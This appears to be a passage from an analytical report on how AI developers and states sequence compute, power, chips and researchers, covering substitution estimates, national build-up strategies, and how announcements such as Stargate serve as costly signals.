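| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

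Unless σ is close to zero, its exact value makes little difference when one input doubles. It matters much more when one input grows tenfold. A builder whose researchers arrive a few months after its chips may therefore lose little, but the results of building a huge cluster for a tiny team depend much more on σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to compute prices:

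ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

Here H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers appeared to be strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second version using the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models as the input. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute, and added training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make researchers and large experiments near-perfect complements.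 The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

Weak data affect both estimates. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its R&D compute that year on research and experiments than on final training runs. The two sources may define training differently.

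Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate. If research compute is always one-third of training compute, every company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Once the regression controls for training compute, only changes in headcount are left to determine σ.

The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements, not substitutes. The margin of error for the 0.89 estimate easily includes 1, however.

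The order in which a builder should acquire researchers and compute depends on which estimate is right. If σ is about 2.6, the builder can start with whichever is cheaper or available sooner, and a company short of power can partly make up for it by hiring. If σ is near zero, the builder should time researchers and compute to arrive together, which usually means starting on power before recruiting. Research compute would then also have to grow as fast as training compute just to keep existing researchers fully productive.

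OpenAI's rising compute per employee fits both possibilities, since compute became cheaper while models grew. Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but does not model that bottleneck.

A builder that doesn't know σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, should avoid letting either get far ahead of the other. It can hire a core research team early, which costs little compared with the cluster, and add more people as delivery dates become firm. Even if compute can substitute for researchers, a site still needs electricians and operators, because extra chips can't replace missing wiring or maintenance.

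### AI systems doing staff work

AI systems could shorten the hiring and training stage by doing some of the work of researchers and engineers. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude models wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. Anthropic also said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

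These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much work Claude led and published the coding figures in a prospectus for selling shares. The company could face legal claims if the prospectus were false, which is some reason to trust the counts. But a count of code doesn't show whether the code is useful or how long people spent checking it.

According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. This shows that the researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure what they achieve with them.

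The gain in research is probably much smaller than 45-fold, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that coding. The same work now takes the engineer 64% of a week, so they can do about 1.6 times as much. If checking the AI's code takes 10% of the original week, they can do only about 1.35 times as much. Even an AI that writes code instantly can't raise output much further until it also does more of the planning and checking.

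*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same limit for a whole company. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, a shortage of people for the other parts could hold back progress, and additional compute for agents would be worth less. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, which said in September that people still set its research priorities. Its agents had also needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

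Anthropic and OpenAI have also continued to hire, which suggests that AI has not removed the need to recruit. This does not rule out that AI has replaced researchers, since many of the openings are in sales and the companies are expanding quickly.

AI agents run on chips, so using them to save staff time increases the need for compute. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. A builder that relies on agents may need fewer programmers, but it must get power and chips sooner. It will still need experienced people to choose the research and check the results, who are among the staff that take longest to train.

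## How states order their build-ups

A state can supply parts of a build-up that a company has to buy or apply for. It can grant land and permits, direct power to a site, fund universities and admit skilled migrants. If its companies make chips or chip-making tools, it can also decide which other countries get them. But most states lack AI chips and people who have run large clusters. US companies design nearly all the leading chips and operate the largest sites, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips.

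States therefore tend to begin with land and power, which they control, and then look for chips. China has done this on the largest scale. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

### China: power and halls before chips

In 2022, Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to build data centres in western provinces with cheap wind and solar power and connect them to customers in the crowded east. The industry ministry, MIIT, then set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

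Power was the easy part of China's build-up. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool data centres there for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) points out that Beijing also appears to want data centres to absorb surplus renewable power. That gave Beijing a reason to build early even without enough chips.

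Local governments built more than they could fill. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres although it was not one of the plan's chosen clusters, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relayed Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, put utilisation as low as 20–30% and said that more than 100 projects had collapsed in 2024. These figures may share a source, and neither report defines utilisation.

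Many of the idle centres already had chips. TechSpot quotes a data-centre project manager as saying of the market, "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers". The western sites lacked customers, fast fibre links and skilled operators, according to The Strategist. Services that need an instant response also had to run near their users in the east. In terms of the bottleneck rule, these centres had power, halls and chips, but very low utilisation.

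Beijing responded by reviewing the whole sector and planning a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. It also told data centres to reach at least 60% utilisation, and barred new large ones in cities where existing sites were less than half used. From November 2025, it paid up to half the electricity bill of data centres that used Chinese chips.

It's unclear how many of the idle centres have since filled up. Demand has grown: Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could not meet orders even at home in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But buyers who want new chips in large, well-connected clusters may have no use for old ones in a remote province. Sixth Tone argues that the idle centres are not necessarily a sunk cost, which is more plausible for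 the buildings and their power connections than for the ageing chips inside.

China's next plan is more centralised. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft under which state telecoms companies would run most of the new centres and link them into one network by 2028, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology. The $295 billion would be spread over five years and excludes private companies such as Alibaba. In November 2026 the government called for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

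Estimates of China's current AI computing capacity differ by a factor of two. Xinhua reports 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, it equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or one and a half times Colossus 2. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, estimates 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Its total includes smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent from foreign clouds without having to import the chips.

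### Huawei's Horinger site

The best view of a Chinese site built around domestic chip designs comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Land clearing at this Inner Mongolian campus began in October 2023, and Epoch estimates its growth as follows:

| Date | Buildings working | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41 |
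| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 | 104 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 | 141 |

Despite abundant power, construction at Horinger was slower than at Abilene. Its first building took 20 months from land clearing, compared with 16 at Abilene. Horinger had 170 MW after 34 months, while Abilene reached 824 MW in about 29.

Epoch AI's November 2026 study put Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's. By the end of that month, growth at Colossus 2 had reduced the share to about 5.5%. Part of the gap comes from Horinger's weaker chips, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

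Cheap electricity keeps the cost of this inefficiency low relative to what the chips can earn. Each H100-equivalent at Horinger needs about 1.3 kW more IT power than one at Abilene, which costs about $730 a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the usual overhead for cooling. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour earns about $21,000 a year. China's cheap electricity can therefore make weak chips worth running, but it doesn't increase the number of chips available.

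According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch worked out the Horinger site's power from its cooling equipment, but estimated its chips from Huawei's sales, at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. The site is therefore not independent evidence of how many chips China has. It is better evidence that power is not the limit, since its 304 MW substation exceeds the roughly 220 MW that the three working buildings probably need.

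### Why China is short of chips

The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 23 million.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch expects about 430,000 of the chips to use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or memory that it smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. Judging by their rated speeds, these chips account for about two-fifths of Huawei's compute for the year.

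Epoch also expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, so next year's production will depend much more on Chinese memory makers.

Customers are already competing for this output. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly wants to fill a 1 GW site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). At Horinger's current density, filling it would take more than half of Huawei's estimated compute output for 2026.

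US export policy only partly explains China's shortage of compute. Since January 2026, the US has considered applications to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Bloomberg reported in mid-2026 that shipments had not begun, and took this as a sign of China's growing confidence in domestic chips. China is therefore accepting some of its shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

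China is also recruiting staff abroad. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. The head of Strider, a company that sells security intelligence, told SpaceNews that Chinese state recruitment of AI scientists in the US had risen sharply. Strider profits from concern about such recruitment, so this is weak evidence. Neither the visa nor the state recruitment would quickly provide operators for remote western sites.

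### The United Arab Emirates: a licence for each stage

The UAE has money, land and power, but needs US permission to import advanced chips. In May 2025, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its US partners announced a 5 GW campus. G42 is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026.

This build-up happens in stages because the US government decides whether to license each tranche of chips for export. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At Abilene's density, these chips would use about 72 MW, a little over a third of the first phase. They would provide about 89,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger had after almost three years.

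Building halls before the licences arrive is a reasonable gamble. At Epoch's rates, buildings and utility works for 200 MW cost about $2.4 billion. If G42 instead waited for a licence and then needed 16 months to open the halls, the time Crusoe took for its first building at Abilene, it would lose about $4.1 billion in rent after chip costs, at IREN's five-year rates. If the halls were worthless without a licence, building early would be profitable on average whenever the chance of getting one was above 37%. That threshold would be higher if waiting only postponed the income.

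Announced opening dates in the UAE need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied a US site and a different Emirati site, in Ajman, and found that company announcements did not always match activity at the sites.

The UAE relies on foreign operators and long-term visas for staff, and it founded a graduate university for AI in Abu Dhabi in 2019. This order gets experienced people to the first site quickly, but leaves the UAE dependent on the US for chips and operators.

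### The European Union: from AI factories to gigafactories

The EU started with public supercomputers. By October 2025, it had chosen 19 AI factories, which combine access to these machines with training and support for start-ups and researchers. The largest European machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and roughly 2% of the compute at Colossus 2.

The European Commission then proposed up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Based on Epoch's figures for Abilene, five such sites would need about 1 GW of IT power and cost $39 billion, so private investors would have to provide much of the money. A call for interest in 2025 drew 76 proposals in 16 countries. Because the proposals were not binding, they are better evidence that companies wanted subsidies than that customers wanted the compute.

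Europe lacks its own leading AI chips and large AI developers that could fill its data centres. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs, but no European company makes chips that rival Nvidia's. The EU also has less control over land and electricity than the governments in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, because its member states handle permits and grids.

The EU's staff programme includes €500 million for 2025–27 to attract researchers from abroad. Starting with small public machines has given European researchers experience and limited potential losses, but it has done less to prepare the power supply that gigafactories will need.

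### India: a shared pool of chips

India began by renting chips instead of building sites. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, cloud companies offer chips through a shared portal and the state pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. The original goal was 10,000 chips, but the pool had reached about 38,000 by the end of 2025. Users paid about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per chip-hour, less than a third of IREN's price on a five-year contract.

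This order gets compute to users quickly and lets the state stop paying if demand is weak. But it spreads the chips across several companies' data centres, which suits many small teams better than one very large training run. Sarvam AI, a start-up the government chose to build Indian models, received 4,096 H100s, about a tenth of the later pool.

India still lacks domestic AI chips and a public cluster of frontier size. Foreign companies may provide larger sites, such as the $15 billion hub that Google announced in Visakhapatnam in October 2025. The IndiaAI Mission funds doctoral students and AI courses, though many Indian researchers take jobs abroad.

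### The United States: private chips, public land

The US has the opposite problem from China. Its companies can get the best chips and have experienced operators, but often wait years for power. Private developers decide what to build, and the federal government mainly tries to remove obstacles. In July 2025, the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for AI data centres, and President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. These measures can't override the states, some of which have paused approvals.

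The main federal research programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform, and to demonstrate a first working version within 270 days. It aims to speed up science, and it leaves the developers' clusters privately owned.

Immigration policy has made staffing harder. In September 2025, the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, and it has also restricted visas for Chinese students.

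### Proposals for an "AI Manhattan Project"

Some people want the US government to take a much larger role, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme to develop AI as capable as people. *Situational Awareness*, in its chapter *The Project*, predicted that Washington would consider whether it needed one around 2026 or 2027 and have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on security, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab.

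*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity, aerospace and the internet. One reader replied that those industries had no choke point like uranium enrichment, whereas AI may have one in its huge clusters and secret methods. As of late 2026, private companies still owned and ran the largest US clusters.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what such a project could achieve for Epoch AI. They assumed that the government would start it, pool private compute, and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Apollo's peak share, about 0.8%, equals $244 billion a year. Three years of spending would then pay for a 100-day training run of:

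0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The 0.8 at the start is the share of money spent on hardware. The terms in brackets account for chips improving by 30% a year. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the factor of 2 accounts for switching to 8-bit. The chips run at 40% of their peak speed, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds.

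Berg and Ho also projected that Nvidia's US sales would come to 27 million H100-equivalents. Their main estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Pooling existing compute would account for about a year of the acceleration, even without further state help.

The assumption about money is now out of date. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of national income in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, well above the Apollo programme's peak share. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone is 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The estimate of available chips therefore looks low, and a state project would add more by pooling what companies already have than by increasing its spending.

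The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, which implies about 4,000 per megawatt of IT power. Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt, and at that density the project would need about 22 GW. One likely reason is that they multiplied the power by the same 40% utilisation, although chips running at 40% of their peak speed can still draw most of their peak power. Nvidia's newer chips will reduce the difference, but a project that pooled all US compute would also have to use the older ones.

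The government could avoid moving the chips by training one model across many existing sites, which already have power. It would then have to make distant clusters work closely together and take the chips from their current users. At $2.40 per chip-hour, 27 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $156 billion over 100 days.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other obstacles. Developers need time for smaller test runs before a huge one, and a war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies just as support for the project grew. A single project would also end the competition between developers who now try different methods in parallel.

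### Whether starting with the easy part helped

| | Acquired first | Could not readily buy | Effect of this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Power and halls | Enough advanced chips | Ready sites, but much early capacity sat idle |
| **UAE** | Land, power and finance | Chips without US licences | Probably faster, as long as licences arrive |
| **EU** | Public supercomputers | Frontier-scale customers | Useful experience, but little capacity |
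| **India** | Rented chips | A frontier-scale public cluster | Quick access for small teams |
| **US** | Chips and experienced operators | Power at short notice | The most compute, with costly workarounds for power |

The US has by far the most compute, and its companies began with the parts other countries find hardest to get. That order may not have caused the lead, because the US also had the richest developers and the main chip designers. But companies that already had chips and customers could get power sooner by renting turbines or reusing old factories, while China has found no comparable substitute for advanced memory.

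A state that expects to get chips later can still sensibly build power and halls first, since these make up less than a third of a site's cost and last much longer than chips. China's idle centres went wrong mainly because local governments also bought chips before they had customers, operators or good network links. Well-placed halls without chips would have kept more of their value. If Beijing and Washington both allowed 3 million H200s into China, the chips would need about 3.2 GW of IT power, and China could probably house them sooner than a country that had waited for the chips before building.

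## What builders announce, and to whom

Builders often announce capacity years before it is running. An announcement can bring immediate benefits, such as cheaper loans, an earlier place in a supplier's queue, or a rival's decision not to build. A builder with no firm plan would like the same benefits, so the audience has to ask whether such a builder would have made the same announcement. Economists and political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that convey intent because they would not be worthwhile for a builder without it.

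### Capacity that deters and promises that bind

Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established firms can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. This works partly because the firms can't undo the investment. Some of the capacity may stand idle as long as no newcomer appears.

Avinash Dixit added in 1980 that a newcomer will ignore a threat to flood the market if the established firm would lose money by carrying it out. Spare capacity therefore deters rivals only if its owner would use it after they arrive, which is likely if the owner has already paid most of the cost.

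AI chips fit this condition well. At the rates used earlier, an H100 and its share of the server cost about $0.79 an hour over four years, while their electricity costs about $0.08 an hour at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner will keep selling chip-hours at any price above its running costs, but a newcomer also has to recover the price of its chips. Capacity rented with a 90-day exit clause should deter rivals much less, because the developer can leave and stop paying rent.

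Deterrence is also weak during a shortage, when a newcomer can sell whatever it builds. Uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive, because the owner needs enough capacity to discourage rivals even if demand turns out high.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) models how leaders show other states that a threat is serious. A leader can sink costs by spending money immediately, for example on mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that harms the leader only if they break it. In the model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

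Suppose that being believed when it says it will build is worth $10 billion to a builder that intends to do so and $3 billion to one that doesn't. Both would spend $2 billion to look serious, so spending that much doesn't show which one intends to build. Only the serious builder would spend $5 billion, which leaves it with a gain of $5 billion. If it instead signs a contract with a $5 billion penalty for not building, the other builder still won't sign one, and the serious builder keeps the full $10 billion as long as it builds. But if demand collapses, it must pay the penalty or build something it no longer wants.

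Many real acts combine the two methods. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, and in his model bluffing becomes possible. Groundworks at a data centre similarly cost money and reduce the cost of finishing it, so a half-built campus does not prove that its owner will complete it.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the signaller will pay later, like those in a take-or-pay contract. The signaller pays reducible costs now but can offset them by keeping its word. A finished data hall is an example, since a builder that goes ahead would have to pay for one anyway.

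Quek tested these ideas on 1,707 American adults, who judged whether an imaginary country would carry out a threat of war. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even at 2, while the other kinds did so only at 10. If lenders and suppliers respond the same way, modest spending on foundations would persuade them more than an unrecoverable fee of the same size. But they review contracts as part of their work, so they may judge differently.

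### From press statement to finished hall

| Act | Cost at the time | Cost of backing out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Almost nothing | Some reputation | The builder wants people to expect capacity |
| Letter of intent | Legal work | Some reputation | Two companies are interested in a deal |
| Permit | Fees and engineering studies | Almost nothing more | The builder wants the right to build |
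| Turbine order | Usually a deposit | The deposit, unless another buyer takes the order | The builder expects to need power, perhaps at another site |
| Signed minimum payment | Little | Up to the whole minimum | The builder expects to have a use for the capacity |
| Finished hall | About $12 billion per gigawatt, with land and utility works | Whatever a new tenant or buyer won't cover | The builder has spent the money, but still needs chips |

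Permits can be valuable even to a builder that hasn't decided to build. In November 2026, Texas allowed the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, at OpenAI's Shackelford campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa says her promised pause can't stop data centres that already have permits, so developers have a reason to collect them before she takes office on 19 January. Construction at Shackelford is therefore better evidence of intent than the permit. Cleanview expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW of on-site gas by that date, on top of about 26 GW so far.

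Requests for grid connections can be even weaker evidence of what will be built. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that large users have asked to connect 474 GW to the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. The chair of the state's utility commission said much of this load would never come. Under a 2025 law, applicants must now prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests. These rules make speculative requests more expensive, so the remaining requests should be better evidence of real plans.

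A signed commitment to a minimum payment is strong evidence only if the buyer can pay. Quek notes that future instalments can create a commitment problem, because the signaller might stop paying. A supplier therefore has more reason to trust this commitment from a company with large cash reserves than from one that needs another funding round.

### One announcement, six audiences

On 21 January 2025, three company heads joined President Trump at the White House to launch Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately.

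**Suppliers** could treat the pledge as a hint of future orders, though turbine makers have good reason to wait for deposits because they lost money when the last gas boom collapsed. A large pledge can also weaken the builder's bargaining position, because suppliers learn how much equipment it needs.

**Lenders and investors** needed to know who would pay. DataCenter Dynamics reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was responsible for Stargate's finances and OpenAI for its operations. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, had promised $100 billion of US investment only a month earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* Some of the money may therefore appear in both pledges. Mint's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank announce 5 new Stargate data centers* reported that Oracle's shares fell 4.4% during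 the day but rose 1.7% after hours when the partners announced five more sites that September.

**Recruits** could hope for more chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the seven US Stargate sites could eventually power the equivalent of 20 million H100s. That would be 2,500 for each of the 8,000 employees OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026, more than five times the number per employee at the end of 2025. But a researcher who joined because of the pledge had to wait eight months for the first building at Abilene to become fully operational.

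Rivals could respond to an announcement by giving up or by building faster. During a shortage, they are more likely to build faster. Announcements of warships had a similar effect in Britain's naval scare of 1909.

Announcements to **governments** stressed jobs and national strength. Just Security recorded Trump's promise of "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately". A policy blueprint by OpenAI (2025) later presented building AI infrastructure as a way to revive declining regions and keep pace with China. OpenAI needed permits and power, and Trump wanted good economic news, so both benefited from announcing a large round number whether or not the money arrived on time.

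Residents had to weigh jobs and tax revenue against noise and demands on power and water. Oracle representatives have said that the Abilene campus will provide 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city. Kern notes that The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The two job figures may count different things, but the difference matters to residents who want to work there.

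### What Stargate has delivered

By the end of November 2026, almost half of Stargate's four-year schedule had passed. In April, Epoch had found only one of the seven US sites, Abilene, in operation, and the first buildings at the others were due late in the year at the earliest. If all eight buildings at Abilene are now operating, as Epoch estimates, the campus has about 1.2 GW of facility power, or 12% of the 10 GW that OpenAI later gave as Stargate's goal. The campus's estimated cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

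These percentages understate progress, because the partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, and OpenAI counts projects with the cloud company CoreWeave towards Stargate. But counting Abilene as a result of the pledge is generous, since Crusoe began clearing the land there eight months before the White House event.

OpenAI has also changed how it measures success. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported nearly 7 GW of "planned capacity" and expected to finish "securing" the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of that year, ahead of schedule. A builder can secure a site with a contract long before it invests most of the money. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) described the goal as 10 GW by 2029 and planned capacity as "well beyond halfway" there. This suggests OpenAI had not secured all 10 GW by the end of 2025.

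| What OpenAI or its partners said in September 2025 | Later evidence | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The first Shackelford building will arrive in the second half of 2026 | A state filing gives a completion date of 15 February 2027 | Delay of at least six weeks |
| The Lordstown site in Ohio is on track to operate in 2026 | In April 2026, Epoch saw cleared land but no large data centre | Probable delay |
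| Lordstown and Milam County, Texas, can reach 1.5 GW within 18 months | Epoch expects Milam County to reach its full 1.2 GW in late 2028 | Delay of more than a year and a half |
| Abilene may expand | OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 | Reversal at that site |

The Abilene reversal did not necessarily reduce the total, because OpenAI chose to put the capacity elsewhere. The delays are less serious than they look in that "can reach" was never a firm promise. But the wait for computing is longer than the wait for delivery, because equipment must still be installed and tested after a building is finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six months for this, which puts the first working building in August 2027.

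Stargate could still reach its goal. In April, Epoch expected more than 9 GW by 2029, with most sites finishing in the last quarter of 2028. To reach 10 GW by January 2029, the partners would have to add about 0.34 GW a month, roughly six times the average since the pledge. Several large campuses are under construction, so the pace will probably increase, but a delay of a few months at the biggest sites would make Stargate miss the date.

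### OpenAI's spending totals

OpenAI publicly told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A private presentation from July put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Part of the roughly 43% increase may come from a change in definition, since the July total covers computing power and infrastructure, while OpenAI described the February total only as compute.

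The two audiences also had different concerns. OpenAI presented the February figure as a more moderate one, which would reassure investors who feared overspending. It prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, where a larger figure could help convince a supplier that demand would last. OpenAI may have believed both figures when it gave them, but neither commits it to spending the money.

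OpenAI would need rapid growth to afford the larger total. The July presentation projected that revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the compute bill alone. Yet OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan explains that spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction.

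Investors have since become more cautious. In November, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, VietnamPlus reported. It had sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. More money may follow, but the amount raised and the valuation are a better test of investors' confidence than their reaction to a spending target, because they had to put money in.

### SpaceX's claim of 10 GW in 2027

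Elon Musk said in 2026 that he was "highly confident" SpaceX could build 10 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027. According to SpaceX's quarterly filing, quoted in Heffernan (2026), *SpaceX*, its AI chips had a total power draw of 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Musk's figure is about ten times that 1 GW increase. At Epoch's rates, 10 GW of IT power would cost about $380 billion.

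The figure in the filing is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each can draw, so it may include chips that have no electricity yet. Skidmore notes that it is unclear how much of the capacity Musk claims around Memphis is operating. Musk's promise of 10 GW is hard to test unless he specifies whether it means finished buildings, installed chips or working chips.

SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Tom's Hardware summarises, thinks the target is realistic if everything goes well. It counts 9 GW of potential capacity at the sites it tracks, and thinks Tesla may be making electrical equipment in ready-to-install modules, which would let SpaceX avoid the long waits other builders face. But SpaceX has to give up about half of its 2.5 GW of Memphis turbines by July 2027, so most of the new capacity would need other power sources or other sites.

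Kern reports that the first data-centre permit Texas issued after its freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase. That sum would pay for about 0.6 GW of data-centre capacity with chips, or 2 GW of buildings without them.

Musk's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. On 25 September, he said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips and that 220,000 more would be fully operational the next week and another 220,000 in November. That would bring the total to 990,000. Epoch's estimate for the end of November is equivalent to only about 580,000 chips of this kind. The new chips may be late, or they may be in the neighbouring MiniHard building, which Epoch may not count as part of Colossus 2.

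It is too early to count the 10 GW claim as delayed or reversed, because 2027 hasn't begun. SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction in November, and the money it has already spent on that capacity shows serious intent. Musk's confidence is the main public evidence for much of the rest.

### Calls for restraint while purchases continue

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should coordinate on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

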